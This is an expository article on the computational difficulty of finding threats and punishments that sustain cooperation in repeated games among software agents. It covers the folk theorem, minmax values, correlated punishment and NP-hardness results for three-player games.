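# Computational limits on enforcing cooperative equilibria among AI agents

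## Repeated games, threats, and what it means to compute them

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. Game theorists use repeated games to explain how self-interested parties can cooperate when no court will enforce their promises, because whoever breaks an agreement loses the others' later cooperation. Price-fixing cartels are a textbook case. Software agents that bid, trade or share a network on their owners' behalf also meet repeatedly, so the threat of losing cooperation could in principle keep them to an agreement.

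To make the threat work, though, the players have to find an agreement, a severe enough punishment, and some assurance that no player would gain by cheating. Classical game theory assumes they can find all of these. Computer scientists have asked how long it takes, and their answers vary enormously with the game and with how much computing power they assume a cheating player has.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

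In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below (row player's first) are the ones in Robert Axelrod's 1984 book on cooperation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry treats them as the common values.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

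A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who meet once and care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

When a game is repeated, players weigh future payoffs as well as current ones. The one-round game is called the stage game. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. It can represent the players' patience or the probability that another round will follow. The players don't know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round because they would have no future cooperation to lose, then in the round before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

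Now let each player follow a simple rule: cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect forever. A player who keeps to the rule collects 3 in every round, worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who breaks the rule collects 5 once. The other player then defects for good, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 a round, so the total is 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this total and the total from cooperating by 1 − γ gives per-round averages of 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ for cheating and 3 for cooperating. Keeping to the rule is therefore at least as good as cheating exactly when γ ≥ 1/2. When γ is 0.9, cheating averages 1.4 a round, which is worse than cooperating. When γ is 0.3, it averages 3.8, and the rule no longer sustains cooperation. Delaying the betrayal does not help, since the player faces the same comparison whenever it comes.

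So when γ is at least 1/2, the two copies of this rule form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A different punishment would not lower this threshold. A player who always defects gets at least 1 in every round no matter what the other does, so permanent defection is already the harshest punishment possible in this game. When γ is below 1/2, no pair of strategies can sustain cooperation in every round.

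### The folk theorem

That floor of 1 has a counterpart in every game. A player's threat value, which many authors call its minmax value, is the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold it when each of them randomises independently and the player replies as well as it can. Writing u for the player's payoff, a for its own action and α for the others' independent random choices,

threat value = min over α of (max over a of u(a, α)).

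An opponent can sometimes hold a player to a lower payoff by randomising. In matching pennies, an example from Manea's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2016), the player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they do not. If the opponent has to settle on heads or tails in advance, the player can match that choice and win 1, but if the opponent tosses the coin, the player can get no more than 0 on average. No equilibrium of a repeated game with public moves can give a player less than its threat value, because the player can work out the mix of actions it faces in the coming round and choose the best reply.

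Two more terms complete the vocabulary. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can reach it by averaging over outcomes of the stage game. It is individually rational if nobody gets less than its threat value. The folk theorem is the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, essentially any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its threat value. (Game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, hence the name.)

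Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, sketch the usual proof. The players agree on a repeating cycle of moves whose long-run average is the payoff they want. Everyone follows the cycle as long as everyone else does. If one player deviates, all the others switch to the mix of actions that holds the deviator to its threat value, and they never switch back. To see why this deters, suppose that following the plan from here on is worth v a round to some player, that its threat value is θ, and that M is the most it could ever get in one round. Deviating brings at most M once and θ a round afterwards, or (1 − γ)M + γθ on the per-round scale. This is no better than v when

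γ ≥ (M − v)/(M − θ).

Because v is larger than θ, the right-hand side is below 1, so a patient enough player will not deviate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it equals (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, as before.

This argument also applies to unfair agreements. Suppose players A and B alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Both averages exceed 1, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain the arrangement, though B must be much more patient than before. B is most tempted to defect in the mutually cooperative round, because its next payoff would be 0, and resisting that temptation requires a γ of at least about 0.84. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. The folk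 theorem describes what threats can support but does not predict what players will do.

Work on computation often uses the ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone. Some tolerance is natural because computers work with finite precision. It also relaxes the thresholds slightly. For example, with γ at 0.49, a player who cheats in the Prisoner's Dilemma would average 3.04 instead of 3, so the cooperative rule is still an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.04.

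A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because its strategies must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that begin with somebody breaking the agreement. This rules out threats that the punishers would rather not carry out when the time comes, which Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) describe as empty threats in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*.

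### The plan, the punishment and the best reply

To use the folk theorem, an agent has to compute a plan, a punishment and a best reply.

The plan is a schedule of moves. Feasible payoffs are weighted averages of entries in the payoff table, so designing a plan means choosing weights that leave every player better off than under punishment, then spreading them over a cycle of rounds. Some versions of the theorem have the players choose among outcomes by a public lottery. Manea notes that patient players can follow a fixed schedule instead, provided it keeps everyone's future payoff close to the target throughout. How low a plan may push a player's payoff depends on that player's threat value, so the plan and the punishment are not really separate problems. Agents with only a rough estimate of the threat values can still manage if they choose a plan that gives every player well above the estimate.

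The punishment specifies the probability with which each punisher should take each action so that the deviator's best reply earns it as little as possible. These probabilities are obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a game with three players and fifty actions each.

The best reply matters because strategies form an equilibrium only if each is a best reply to the others. To know that it would not benefit from cheating, an agent must know what the most profitable form of cheating would yield, and that could be any strategy in the repeated game, however elaborate. The best reply is easy to find against the rule "defect forever after the first defection", but may be impossible to compute against an arbitrary program. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) builds on results from the 1990s showing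 that some programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have a best reply that no program can compute.

Agents also need computation at two different times. In the model that Borgs and colleagues use, a strategy is a program with limited running time that takes in the history of play and returns the probabilities for the next action. Somebody has to find such programs before play starts, and then each program has to run in every round. A punishment that takes a supercomputer a month to find may take almost no time to carry out, while a program that is short and easy to write may need an enormous calculation at every move.

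### Why secret coordination matters

With three or more players, the punishers face a difficulty that a lone punisher does not. In one such game, punishers 1 and 2 each pick H or T, while player 3 picks L or R. Player 3's payoffs are as follows.

| Punishers' choices | Player 3 picks L | Player 3 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Both H | 1 | 0 |
| Both T | 0 | 1 |
| One H, one T | 1 | 1 |

The punishers succeed only if they choose the same letter and player 3 guesses wrongly which one it is.

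Suppose the punishers randomise independently. Punisher 1 plays H with probability p, and punisher 2 plays H with probability q. Player 3's expected payoff is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from L and 1 − pq from R. The punishers want both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be as large as possible. But the product of these two terms is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so at least one term is at most 1/4. Player 3 can therefore always get at least 3/4. If both punishers play H with probability 1/2, player 3 gets exactly 3/4, so 3/4 is its threat value.

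If the punishers share a coin that player 3 cannot see, they can both play H on heads and both play T on tails. Player 3 then guesses right half the time and gets 1/2 on average. They cannot push this average any lower, because player 3 can toss its own coin to choose between L and R, which guarantees it at least 1/2 on average whatever they do. This lower figure is the correlated threat value, the lowest average payoff the others can hold a player to when they can coordinate their random choices in secret. It is never higher than the threat value. The coin must be hidden from player 3, who would otherwise pick the right letter every time and get 1.

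The gap determines which agreements the group can enforce. Punishers who randomise independently cannot enforce a plan that gives player 3 an average payoff of 0.7 a round, because player 3 does better under punishment than under the plan. If the punishers share a secret coin, they can enforce the plan as long as player 3 is patient enough.

Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, describe the same game as a story about two lovers who must choose the same meeting place without their chaperone turning up there. They succeed with probability 1/4 when choosing independently and 1/2 when coordinating secretly. In a two-player game the two threat values are equal, because a single punisher has nobody to coordinate with. Gossner and Hörner also explain why repetition alone does not give the punishers a secret coin. If everyone sees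 all past moves, the punishers share no information that player 3 lacks, so their next choices look independent to player 3.

That changes once player 3 sees less. In one of Gossner and Hörner's examples, the players learn after each round only whether the two punishers' choices matched. Each punisher remembers its own choice, so after a match both know which letter they played, but player 3 does not. They can use that letter as a secret coin flip in the next round. Limited computing power can have a similar effect, because the punishers could use their public moves to send each other encrypted messages that player 3 can't decrypt.

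Secrecy also changes how the punishment is computed. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, observe that the correlated threat value equals the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do, as player 3 did with its own coin. Halpern and colleagues point out that the correlated punishment can be found by linear programming, a standard, fast method for optimising under linear constraints. When punishers randomise independently, their probabilities multiply, as in the pq above, so the constraints are no longer linear.

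### Easy problems, hard problems

Game theorists have traditionally asked whether an equilibrium exists and paid less attention to how to find it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that even when we know something is computable, how efficiently it can be computed is more than a practical question, and that complexity theory sheds light on topics including economic rationality.

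Complexity theorists measure how a method's running time grows with the size of its input. For a game, the input is usually the payoff table. Three players with 10 actions each have 1,000 possible outcomes, with three payoffs apiece, so the table holds 3,000 numbers. With 100 actions each, it holds three million. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. In complexity theory, "feasible" normally means polynomial time. When the time grows with the square, doubling the input quadruples the running time. A method whose time doubles with each item added to the input becomes about a million times slower with twenty more items.

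NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. However long a colouring takes to find, checking it only requires comparing neighbouring regions. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. Borgs and colleagues, for instance, turn colouring puzzles into three-player games in which computing the harshest punishment reveals whether the puzzle has a solution.

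Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, writes that this question, known as P versus NP, has been open since 1971 and that most researchers expect no such method exists. It is still open, but on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had regarded the analogue as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

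NP-hardness is evidence that a computation is infeasible, assuming that P ≠ NP, as nearly everyone does. Encrypted coordination depends on the same assumption. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, warn that an AI solution to P versus NP would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. The danger arises if P = NP and the solution provides a practical method for NP-hard problems. Punishers could then compute threats that had been out of reach, but they would lose the encryption they might have used to coordinate.

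Computer scientists use the complexity class PPAD to describe the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. NP-hardness fits problems that might have no solution, but every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the only difficulty is finding one. PPAD collects search problems of this kind, where a general argument guarantees a solution but the obvious way to find it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot two-player game. Borgs and colleagues note that the difficulty persists for approximate equilibria with quite small ε, and for games in which every payoff is 1 or −1. Adding a small requirement, such as that neither player has a negative payoff, makes the problem NP-hard. PPAD-hardness is somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because a fast method for any NP-hard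 problem would also give fast methods for every problem in PPAD, while nobody knows whether the converse holds.

### One game and a growing family

All of these classifications describe what happens as games get larger. For one fixed game, "polynomial in the size of the game" has no meaning, because the size and the running time are each a single number. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) extends the point to any finite family of games, since one can in principle work out every answer beforehand and store the answers in a table, after which finding one takes constant time. Ordinary chess has 64 squares and finitely many positions, so it is not hard in this technical sense. Proofs that chess, Go or checkers requires exponential time concern the game on an n × n board with n growing, as in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020).

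Searching for a threat value by brute force becomes infeasible as the number of actions grows. In the H/T game, a programmer who had not spotted the algebra could look for player 3's threat value by trying every pair of probabilities in steps of one per cent. That makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, which a computer can check instantly. With 20 actions for each punisher and the same steps, each punisher has about 5 × 10²¹ possible mixes, so there are more than 10⁴³ pairs to try. These counts rule out only this crude method, but NP-hardness is the reason to doubt that any cleverer method avoids such growth across the whole family of games.

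A proof that threat values are NP-hard to compute with three players therefore doesn't make the H/T game any harder. Large games may also be easy, because NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and the games a proof constructs from a colouring puzzle may look nothing like an auction or a shared network. Polynomial-time results need the same care, since a method whose running time grows with the tenth power of the table's size is polynomial but too slow for most purposes.

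Whether hardness theorems matter for software agents depends largely on who knows the game, and when. If a designer knows that two agents will only ever play one small game, the designer can solve it in advance and build the solution into the agents, and the theorems don't rule this out. They apply to agents that must handle whatever game they encounter, with many players or many actions, and have a punishment ready before the next move is due.

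## The view that threats are computable: two players, and games with simple structure

The case for feasible enforcement is strongest with two players. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed how to find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time when two players repeat the same game forever and care about their long-run average payoff. Finding one is PPAD-hard when the game is played only once. Repetition helps because the players only need a schedule of actions that both prefer to being punished, and a single punisher can quickly compute the harshest punishment it can impose.

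### Holding one opponent down

The following game is small enough to solve by hand. A chooses Up or Down, B chooses Left or Right, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Up** | 6, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A plays Down** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

If they play once, B does better with Right whatever A does, and A's best reply to Right is Down, so A gets 3 and B gets 1. Both would get more from Up and Left, but B could then get 5 instead of 2 by switching to Right.

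The algorithm starts with the threat values. To punish A, B ignores its own payoffs and treats the game as zero-sum, as if every point A gained were a point B lost. Suppose B plays Left with probability q. A then expects 6q from Up and 3(1 − q) from Down, and B wants the larger of these to be as small as possible. In other words, B looks for the smallest z that satisfies

6q ≤ z, 3(1 − q) ≤ z, 0 ≤ q ≤ 1.

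The answer is q = 1/3 and z = 2, so A's threat value is 2. If B had to stick to one action, its harshest punishment would be to play Right every time, which leaves A with 3. B can't push A's average below 2, because A can guarantee itself that much by playing Up a third of the time.

This is a linear programme with one variable for each of the punisher's actions, plus z, and one main constraint for each of the deviator's actions. If each player has 50 actions, the programme has 51 variables and 50 such constraints, and ordinary software solves it in a fraction of a second.

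B's threat value is easier to compute. If A plays Up with probability p, B gets 2p from Left and 1 + 4p from Right. Right is always better for B, so A punishes B most by always playing Down (p = 0). B's threat value is therefore 1.

### From threat values to a pair of programs

Any plan that averages more than 2 for A and more than 1 for B is now enforceable. The efficient plans, where neither player can gain unless the other loses, are mixtures of Up–Left (6, 2) and Up–Right (0, 5). Suppose the agents aim for averages of 4 for A and 3 for B, which they reach by giving Up–Left a weight of 2/3 and Up–Right a weight of 1/3.

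Writing the weights as fractions with a common denominator turns them into a schedule, in which each numerator is the number of rounds its outcome is played per cycle. Here the cycle has three rounds: Up–Left, Up–Left, Up–Right. A collects 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 per cycle and B collects 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. With two players, an efficient target never needs more than two different outcomes, but the cycle can be long. A weight of 0.3127, for example, requires 10,000 rounds. A program doesn't have to store 10,000 moves, because it can count 3,127 rounds of one outcome and then 6,873 of the other.

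The players also need punishments, because B has a reason to cheat in the Up–Left rounds and A has one in the Up–Right round, where Down would give it 3 instead of 0. Permanent punishment would deter both, but a much shorter punishment is enough. In their survey *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (2013), Burkov and Chaib-draa describe an automaton with a cycle of cooperative states and a finite run of punishment states, just long enough to cancel the deviator's gain. The players then return to the start of the cycle. According to the survey, Littman and Stone's algorithm uses the same principle.

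In this game two rounds of punishment are enough. If B cheats in the first round of every cycle, it gets 5 and then at most 1 in each punishment round, for an average of at most 7/3 instead of 3. Waiting until the second round gives it 2, 5, 1 and 1, which is slightly worse. If A cheats in the third round, it gets 6, 6 and 3, and then an expected 2 in each punishment round, for an average of 3.8, just short of the 4 it gets by complying. A single round of punishment would fail, because A would then average 4.25.

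Each agent's strategy therefore fits in an automaton with seven states: three for the cycle, two for punishing A and two for punishing B. This is what Littman and Stone mean when they write that finite-state equilibrium strategies can be "expressed succinctly".

Their result is for long-run averages, which in effect assumes extremely patient players. Burkov and Chaib-draa call that case trivial and point out that agents mostly face intermediate discount factors, where a punishment may come too late to matter. In the example, the players need only moderate patience. B is most tempted to deviate in the first round of the cycle, when it can take 5 now and 1 in every later round instead of 2, 2, 5 repeating. Permanent punishment deters B if the discount factor γ is at least about 0.61, and A needs less patience than that.

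### Agreeing on a target

We have not yet given a reason for choosing (4, 3) as the target, and the folk theorem usually allows infinitely many targets. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) extends the method to games that move between states. Munoz de Cote and Littman consider the abundance of targets a drawback, so they aim for the egalitarian point. A player's advantage is its payoff minus its threat value, and the egalitarian point makes the smaller of the two advantages as large as possible. In the example, this point is (4, 3), where both advantages are 2. If the players have nothing to gain from each other, as in a zero-sum game, the algorithm has each of them play defensively instead, which is also an equilibrium.

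An alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' advantages. A third option is to maximise the total payoff. All three rules give enforceable plans in the example, but the plans differ.

| Rule | Schedule | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian point | Up–Left twice, Up–Right once | 4 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | Up–Left five times, Up–Right once | 5 | 2.5 |
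| Largest total | Up–Left every round | 6 | 2 |

Now suppose that A's program is A's strategy from an equilibrium that reaches the egalitarian point, B's program is B's strategy from a different equilibrium that reaches the Nash bargaining solution, and both punish permanently. The first two rounds follow both plans. In the third round A's plan has B playing Right, but B plays Left, which gives A 6 instead of 0. A's program punishes any departure from its plan, even one that benefits A, so it plays Down from the fourth round on. B's plan has A playing Up, so B's program starts punishing A. From then on A averages 2 and B averages 2/3, which is less than B's threat value.

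Using the same rule isn't enough either. The egalitarian point depends on the units in which the programs measure payoffs. If B's program records all of A's payoffs at twice their size, its egalitarian point moves to 3.2 for A and 3.4 for B in the original units. The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem because doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The agents must still start the cycle at the same place and break ties in the same way. Two copies of one program, given the same payoff table, will do all this automatically. Programs from different developers can each compute an equilibrium in polynomial time, but to settle on the same one they need a shared standard or some way to negotiate before play starts.

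Agents might also find a target through play. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) study players who try to minimise regret, the gap between what they earned and what another strategy would have earned once the other players had reacted to it. If all players can do this, they can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria. In experiments, this approach led to more cooperative play in games such as the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by both cooperating but either risks a loss by cooperating alone. However, the approach does not compute threat values, and it too relies on every player running a suitable algorithm.

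### Many players, few actions

Two-player methods also work for large groups whose members interact in pairs. *Polytime Algorithms for One-to-Many Matching Games* (2021) covers markets in which agents choose partners and each matched pair plays its own repeated game. Each pair follows an agreed plan. If one agent deviates, its partner punishes it, so every punishment involves only two players, regardless of the market's size.

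When several players have to punish together, some games remain tractable because the punishers are interchangeable. In an anonymous game, everyone has the same set of actions, and a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others chose each action, but not on which others. Choosing between two wireless channels is close to an anonymous game if each user cares only about how crowded its channel is. Borgs and colleagues proved that when the number of actions is fixed, a program can approximate threat values in polynomial time for any number of players.

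Their proof uses two simplifications. With 100 punishers and two channels, the deviator's payoff depends only on how many punishers turn up on each channel. First, each punisher's probability can be rounded to a multiple of some small step without changing the distribution of that total very much, so the program can search only rounded probabilities. Second, it doesn't matter which punisher uses which probability, so the program only has to choose how many punishers use each one. With steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible probabilities and about 10¹⁰⁴ ways to assign them to the 100 punishers, but only about 4.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose how many punishers use each one.

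For a given step size, this count grows as a fixed power of the number of punishers, as polynomial time requires. But the power increases as the steps get smaller, and the proof needs tiny steps. Going by its error bound, guaranteeing a two-action game's threat value to within a tenth of the largest payoff would require steps of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the power would be in the billions. The bound may well overstate the error by a lot, but the proof alone doesn't give agents a method they could run.

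Another reason Borgs and colleagues play the result down is that a program can also approximate an equilibrium of the one-shot game in these games. Playing that equilibrium in every round is already an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a program doesn't need the folk theorem to find one. This objection seems weaker if the aim is cooperation, which the one-shot equilibrium of a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma does not provide. They left open whether any natural class of games with three or more players has threats that are easy to compute but one-shot equilibria that are hard to compute. They also proved that threat values are hard to compute in some other structured games, namely congestion games and symmetric games with many actions.

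### Punishments that are harsh enough

Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, do not try to find the harshest punishment. A punishment only has to leave the deviator worse off than if it had not deviated, and people cooperate in real life without calculating the worst they could do to each other.

Their basic algorithm considers each player that might need punishing and has every other player pick k of its own actions at random and plan to mix evenly among them. The algorithm computes the punished player's best reply and what that player would earn. It then searches the game's outcomes, one at a time, for an outcome that gives every player at least as much as it would earn under punishment. If it finds one, repeating that outcome forever, with the random mixes as threats, is a Nash equilibrium under long-run average payoffs. Otherwise,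 it reports failure. The punishers mix independently, so they need no secret coordination. The algorithm also doesn't have to read the whole payoff table.

In the game between A and B, with k = 1, this works about half the time. If A draws Down as its threat against B, the program returns Up–Left, which gives both players more than their punishment levels. If A draws Up, B could get 5 even while being punished, so no outcome works, but the program can draw again. The egalitarian schedule also doesn't need the exact mix that the linear program found. B could threaten to play Right forever, which limits A to 3, less than the 4 that A gets from the schedule.

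Andersen and Conitzer proved that the basic algorithm usually succeeds on random games with any number of players. Consider three players with 100 actions each, which gives a payoff table of three million entries. If two players punish the third by each mixing over 7 actions, any reply earns the third player the average of 49 random payoffs, which is usually close to 1/2 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The punished player can choose the best of its 100 replies, so it will do somewhat better than that. According to their bound, there is at least a 99.5% chance that none of the three players can get more than about 0.84 when punished this way. An unread outcome gives all three players more than this with a probability of about 0.45%, so checking about 1,180 outcomes is enough to find one with 99.5% probability. The algorithm therefore succeeds at least 99% of the time after reading about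 18,000 payoffs, or 0.6% of the table.

In a random game here, each player's payoff from each outcome is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This means no action is reliably good for a deviator, because each one earns about the same on average against a handful of random actions. It also means the players' interests are unrelated, so in a two-player game about a quarter of the outcomes will give both players more than 1/2.

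Games that people design are rarely like this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection does well against every strategy. An opponent who mixes evenly between cooperating and defecting limits a defector's payoff to 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, so the threat only just works. In a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are directly opposed, each player must get exactly its threat value, so an approximate punishment is useless. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) similarly shows that when players take turns, a program can find simple equilibria in polynomial time in all but a negligible fraction of games. But that fraction could easily include most of the games that agents play.

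Andersen and Conitzer also tested their approach on other games, using GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate standard types of game. They let the algorithm redraw its random punishments, and counted its running time as if the exact linear-programming method were running alongside, so it could never take more than twice as long as the exact method. With two players, it was faster than the exact method on random games, wars of attrition and the traveller's dilemma, among others, but slower on zero-sum games, location games and majority voting. It was also slower on the Bertrand and Cournot models, in which firms compete on price and on quantity respectively, and which are the standard models of markets where cartels form.

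With two firms this hardly matters, since the exact method is fast enough for all but enormous games. With three players, the linear programme has to assume that the punishers can coordinate in secret. In the three-player tests, it returned an equilibrium that worked without such coordination in about 40% of cases. Trying random punishments as well raised this to more than 80%. Neither method is guaranteed to work for three firms that cannot coordinate in secret and whose market looks nothing like a random game.

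## The view that threats are intractable: the harshest punishment with three or more players

With three or more players, probably no fast method can find the harshest punishment in every game. Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating a player's threat value in a three-player game is NP-hard, including when every payoff is 0 or 1. Their proof is the translation from colouring puzzles mentioned earlier.

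### A game made from a colouring puzzle

The puzzle is a graph with n nodes and some edges between them. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. The graph is 3-colourable if every node can be given one of three colours so that no two neighbours have the same colour.

Punishers 1 and 2 each name a node and a colour for it. At the same time, player 3 picks one of the punishers and guesses which node that punisher is naming. Player 3 gets 1 if the guess is right or if the punishers clash, meaning that they give the same node different colours or give two neighbouring nodes the same colour. Otherwise it gets 0.

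Suppose the graph is 3-colourable and the punishers have agreed on a valid colouring. Each picks one of the n nodes uniformly at random and names it with its agreed colour. They never clash, so player 3 has to rely on its guess and gets 1/n on average. The punishers cannot lower this payoff further, because each must name some node with probability at least 1/n, and player 3 can guess that node. The threat value is therefore exactly 1/n.

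Now suppose the graph is not 3-colourable. If either punisher names some node with probability 1/n + 1/(3n²) or more, player 3 gets at least that much by guessing it. So the punishers have to name each node with probability below this limit. Any n − 1 nodes then take up at most (n − 1)(1/n + 1/(3n²)) of a punisher's probability, which leaves at least 2/(3n) for the remaining one. Any pair of nodes, one from each punisher, therefore comes up with probability at least (2/(3n))² = 4/(9n²).

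Some of these pairs must produce clashes. Suppose each punisher lists a colour for every node in advance, drawn from its own probabilities. If the two lists differ at some node, the punishers clash when they both name it. If the lists are identical, they form a single colouring of the graph, and since no valid colouring exists, two neighbouring nodes must share a colour. Any two lists therefore produce a clash on at least one of the n² pairs, so the probabilities of a clash sum to at least 1 over all the pairs. This means the punishers clash with probability at least 4/(9n²).

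Player 3 can exploit this by guessing punisher 2's node at random. It is right with probability 1/n whatever the punishers do, and when it is wrong it still wins if they clash. For n ≥ 4, its expected payoff is at least

1/n + (1 − 1/n) · 4/(9n²) ≥ 1/n + 1/(3n²).

In a ring of four nodes, two alternating colours are enough, so the threat value is 1/4, or 0.25. Adding both diagonals makes every node a neighbour of every other. Three colours are then too few, and the threat value is at least 1/4 + 1/48, or about 0.271. It is at most 1/3, because the punishers can ignore one node and give each of the other three its own colour.

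With 100 nodes, each punisher has 300 actions and player 3 has 200, so the payoff table has 18 million entries, which a computer can easily handle. The threat value is 0.01 if the graph is 3-colourable and at least about 0.010033 if it is not. The gap between the two cases is 3/N², where N is the largest number of actions any player has. A polynomial-time method that could always tell the two cases apart would solve every colouring puzzle in polynomial time.

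Finding the punishment is no easier than finding the threat value. Given the probabilities for both punishers, a program can quickly work out player 3's expected payoff from each of its actions and take the largest. If the probabilities were close enough to the harshest punishment, that payoff would be enough to determine the threat value, so the hard part must be finding the probabilities. Player 3's task is much easier than the punishers', since it only has to guess the likeliest node or guess at random.

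### Why independent punishers have a harder problem

Punishers who share a secret source of randomness don't need to find a colouring. They can use it to pick one of the n nodes at random, then both name that node and call it red. Their answers never clash, and player 3 guesses the node with probability 1/n. Player 3 can always secure 1/n by guessing at random, so the correlated threat value is 1/n for every graph. Punishers who choose separately need a colour for each node that doesn't clash with any answer the other might give, and a full set of such colours is a colouring of the graph.

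The harshest punishment is also hard to find for a more general reason. With a single punisher, or several who share a secret coin, averaging two harshest punishments gives another, which is part of why linear programming works. This can fail when punishers randomise independently. On the ring of four nodes, the punishers can alternate red and green, or use the same pattern with the colours swapped. If each tosses its own coin to choose a pattern, they choose different patterns half the time, and then they clash in three cases out of four. This raises Player 3's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.53. A program that improves a punishment in small steps can therefore get stuck, because it may have to pass through worse punishments to reach a better one.

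The disadvantage of randomizing independently grows with the number of punishers. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies a version of matching pennies where a team wins only if all its members and their opponent name the same side of the coin. A team of two has the same chance of winning as the punishers in the H/T game, 1/4 if its members randomize independently and 1/2 if they share a secret coin. For a team of three, the chances are 1/8 and 1/2. If each pair in the team of three shares a secret source of randomness but all three share none, their best chance of winning is about 0.278.

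Recent work has found the same divide in games that last many rounds. In an example from *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), two robots push an object towards one side of a sliding door while an opponent decides which side is open. The object breaks if the robots push in different directions. If the robots share a secret source of randomness, they are sure to get the object through eventually, but without one the opponent can hold their probability of success to 1/3. Deciding whether a team can win with probability 1 takes polynomial time if its members share randomness, and is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) if they do not, even for a team of two. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for deciding whether a team can get its probability of winning as close to 1 as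 it likes.

### How rough an answer is still hard

*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the problem remains NP-hard even if agents accept a much larger error than 3/N². The error can be 1/N^c for any constant c above zero, however small. The proof copies every action many times, which increases N without changing the threat value. For example, a game with 100 actions per player and a gap of 0.0003 can become a game with 10,000 actions per player and the same gap, which is now 3/N instead of 3/N². With more copies it becomes 3/√N, and so on.

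This shows less about precision than it seems to, because complexity theorists measure both running time and precision against the size of the table. The table has grown from a million entries to a trillion, but the punishers' problem is the same as before and the gap is still 0.0003.

The harshest punishment is easier to approximate if the allowed error stays fixed as the game grows, such as 0.1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each punisher can then choose uniformly from a list of actions, which may include repeats, instead of using its ideal probabilities. When each player has N actions, lists of about 2 ln N/e² entries are enough for a total error of e, so a program can try every pair of lists. This takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning N raised to a power that grows with log N, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The method is of no practical use, because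 with 100 actions and an error of 0.1, each list has 922 entries and each punisher has more than 10¹³⁹ possible lists.

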